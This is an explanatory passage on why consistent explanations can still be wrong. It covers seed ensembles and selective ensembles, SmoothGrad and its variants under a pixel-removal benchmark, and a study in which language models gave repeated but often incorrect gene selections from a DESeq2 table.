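Thackshanaramana's comparisons showed that models with identical predictions can rank features differently. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that for any yes-or-no classifier, there is another that predicts the same labels but has almost arbitrary gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. The proof takes an unrelated function with the desired gradients and adds a constant in each region so that its sign matches the original label, which leaves the gradients unchanged. Many attribution methods rely on gradients, so their scores can differ just as much between the two classifiers. On a dataset of German credit applicants, similarly accurate networks shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features.

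Combining networks into an ensemble about doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures, averaged over seven datasets. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a fraction c of the variance in one network's attributions is common to all seeds, and that the rest is independent between seeds. Two single networks then have a correlation of c, and two averages of B networks have a correlation of

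Bc / (1 + (B − 1)c).

If c is 0.3, averaging ten networks raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.81. As the number of networks B grows, the correlation approaches 1 for any positive c. A high correlation doesn't show that the shared part is correct, because averaging removes the influence of the seed but keeps whatever the networks share, including any shortcut they all learned.

The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues go further by withholding a prediction unless the leading class has significantly more votes than the runner-up. At a 5 percent significance level, an ensemble of ten networks needs a vote of at least nine to one to make a prediction. An ensemble of five can never make one, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625.

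For 57 percent of the German credit cases, at least two of the single networks trained with different seeds disagreed. Selective ensembles of ten never contradicted each other in the tests, but they withheld a prediction in 29 percent of cases. About 81 percent of the predictions they did make were correct (their overall accuracy divided by the share of cases they answered), compared with 73 percent for single networks. On a dataset about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, about 69 percent of the ensembles' predictions were correct, hardly better than for single networks. So even when at least nine of ten networks agreed, they were wrong in roughly one case in five on the credit data and three in ten on the warfarin data. These errors could be counted because the correct predictions are known, whereas attributions usually have no known correct answers to check against.

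### Averaging over noisy copies of an input

Analysts can also repeat an explanation without retraining the network. The gradient of an image classifier often changes sharply between nearly identical images, so its attribution map looks speckled. SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. The resulting maps look cleaner but do not necessarily show more accurately which pixels matter.

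Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by removing pixels. They ranked the pixels of each image by attribution, replaced the top-ranked share with an uninformative value in both the training and test images, and trained a new network. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall more than it does when pixels are removed at random. Without retraining, accuracy could also fall because the network had never seen images with missing pixels.

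Several widely used methods did no better than random removal. Plain SmoothGrad did no better than the attribution method it averaged, despite needing far more computation. Two variants clearly beat random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

| Pixel | Gradients in four noisy copies | Mean | Mean of squares | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
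| A | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Plain averaging ranks pixel B first, because the large effects of pixel A cancel out. The other two formulas rank A first. With enough noisy copies, all three give reproducible rankings, so reproducibility can't show which formula to use.

The removal test is less suited to showing what the original network used, because a new network can make up for the loss of a pixel on which the original relied heavily. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and networks retrained after 90 percent of the pixels were removed at random still classified most images in a large benchmark correctly. Refitting a model without a feature has the same weakness.

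### Asking a language model the same question ten times

Some researchers ask language models to choose genes for further study, and may trust a choice that the model makes repeatedly. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models from late 2025 a table of gene activity results from DESeq2, a standard statistical program. The table already contained the adjusted p-values, so the correct selection followed directly from the instructions. Riasat asked each question ten times. The models' answers were nearly identical each time but often differed from the reference.

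| Task and comparison (Jaccard index) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes below the usual threshold: agreement with the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Genes just above the threshold: agreement with the reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Top 20 borderline genes: agreement between repeats | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes: agreement with the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0 |
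| Top 20 under two wordings: agreement between wordings | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

For the 20 borderline genes, GPT-5.2 gave the same list ten times. If the list had the requested length, only about five of its genes were in the reference. Gemini 3 gave the correct list every time. A researcher who saw only the repeated answers could not have known which model was correct.

Rewording the question changed the answers more than repeating it did. Gemini 3's lists for the two wordings shared about three of 20 genes. Some change was reasonable, because one wording put more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answer to both wordings, but it had matched none of the reference genes in the other tasks, so its consistency is not good evidence of robustness. In a separate ranking task, it named 20 genes per run that were not in the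 table. A fault in how the table was given to the model could explain this, and would have recurred in every run.

The study covers one dataset, and newer models have since replaced these three, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the problem with the repeats doesn't depend on the model. Each run used the same model, table and instructions, so ten identical answers contain no more information about the genes than one. Checking the selected genes against the p-value column would have exposed the errors after a single run.
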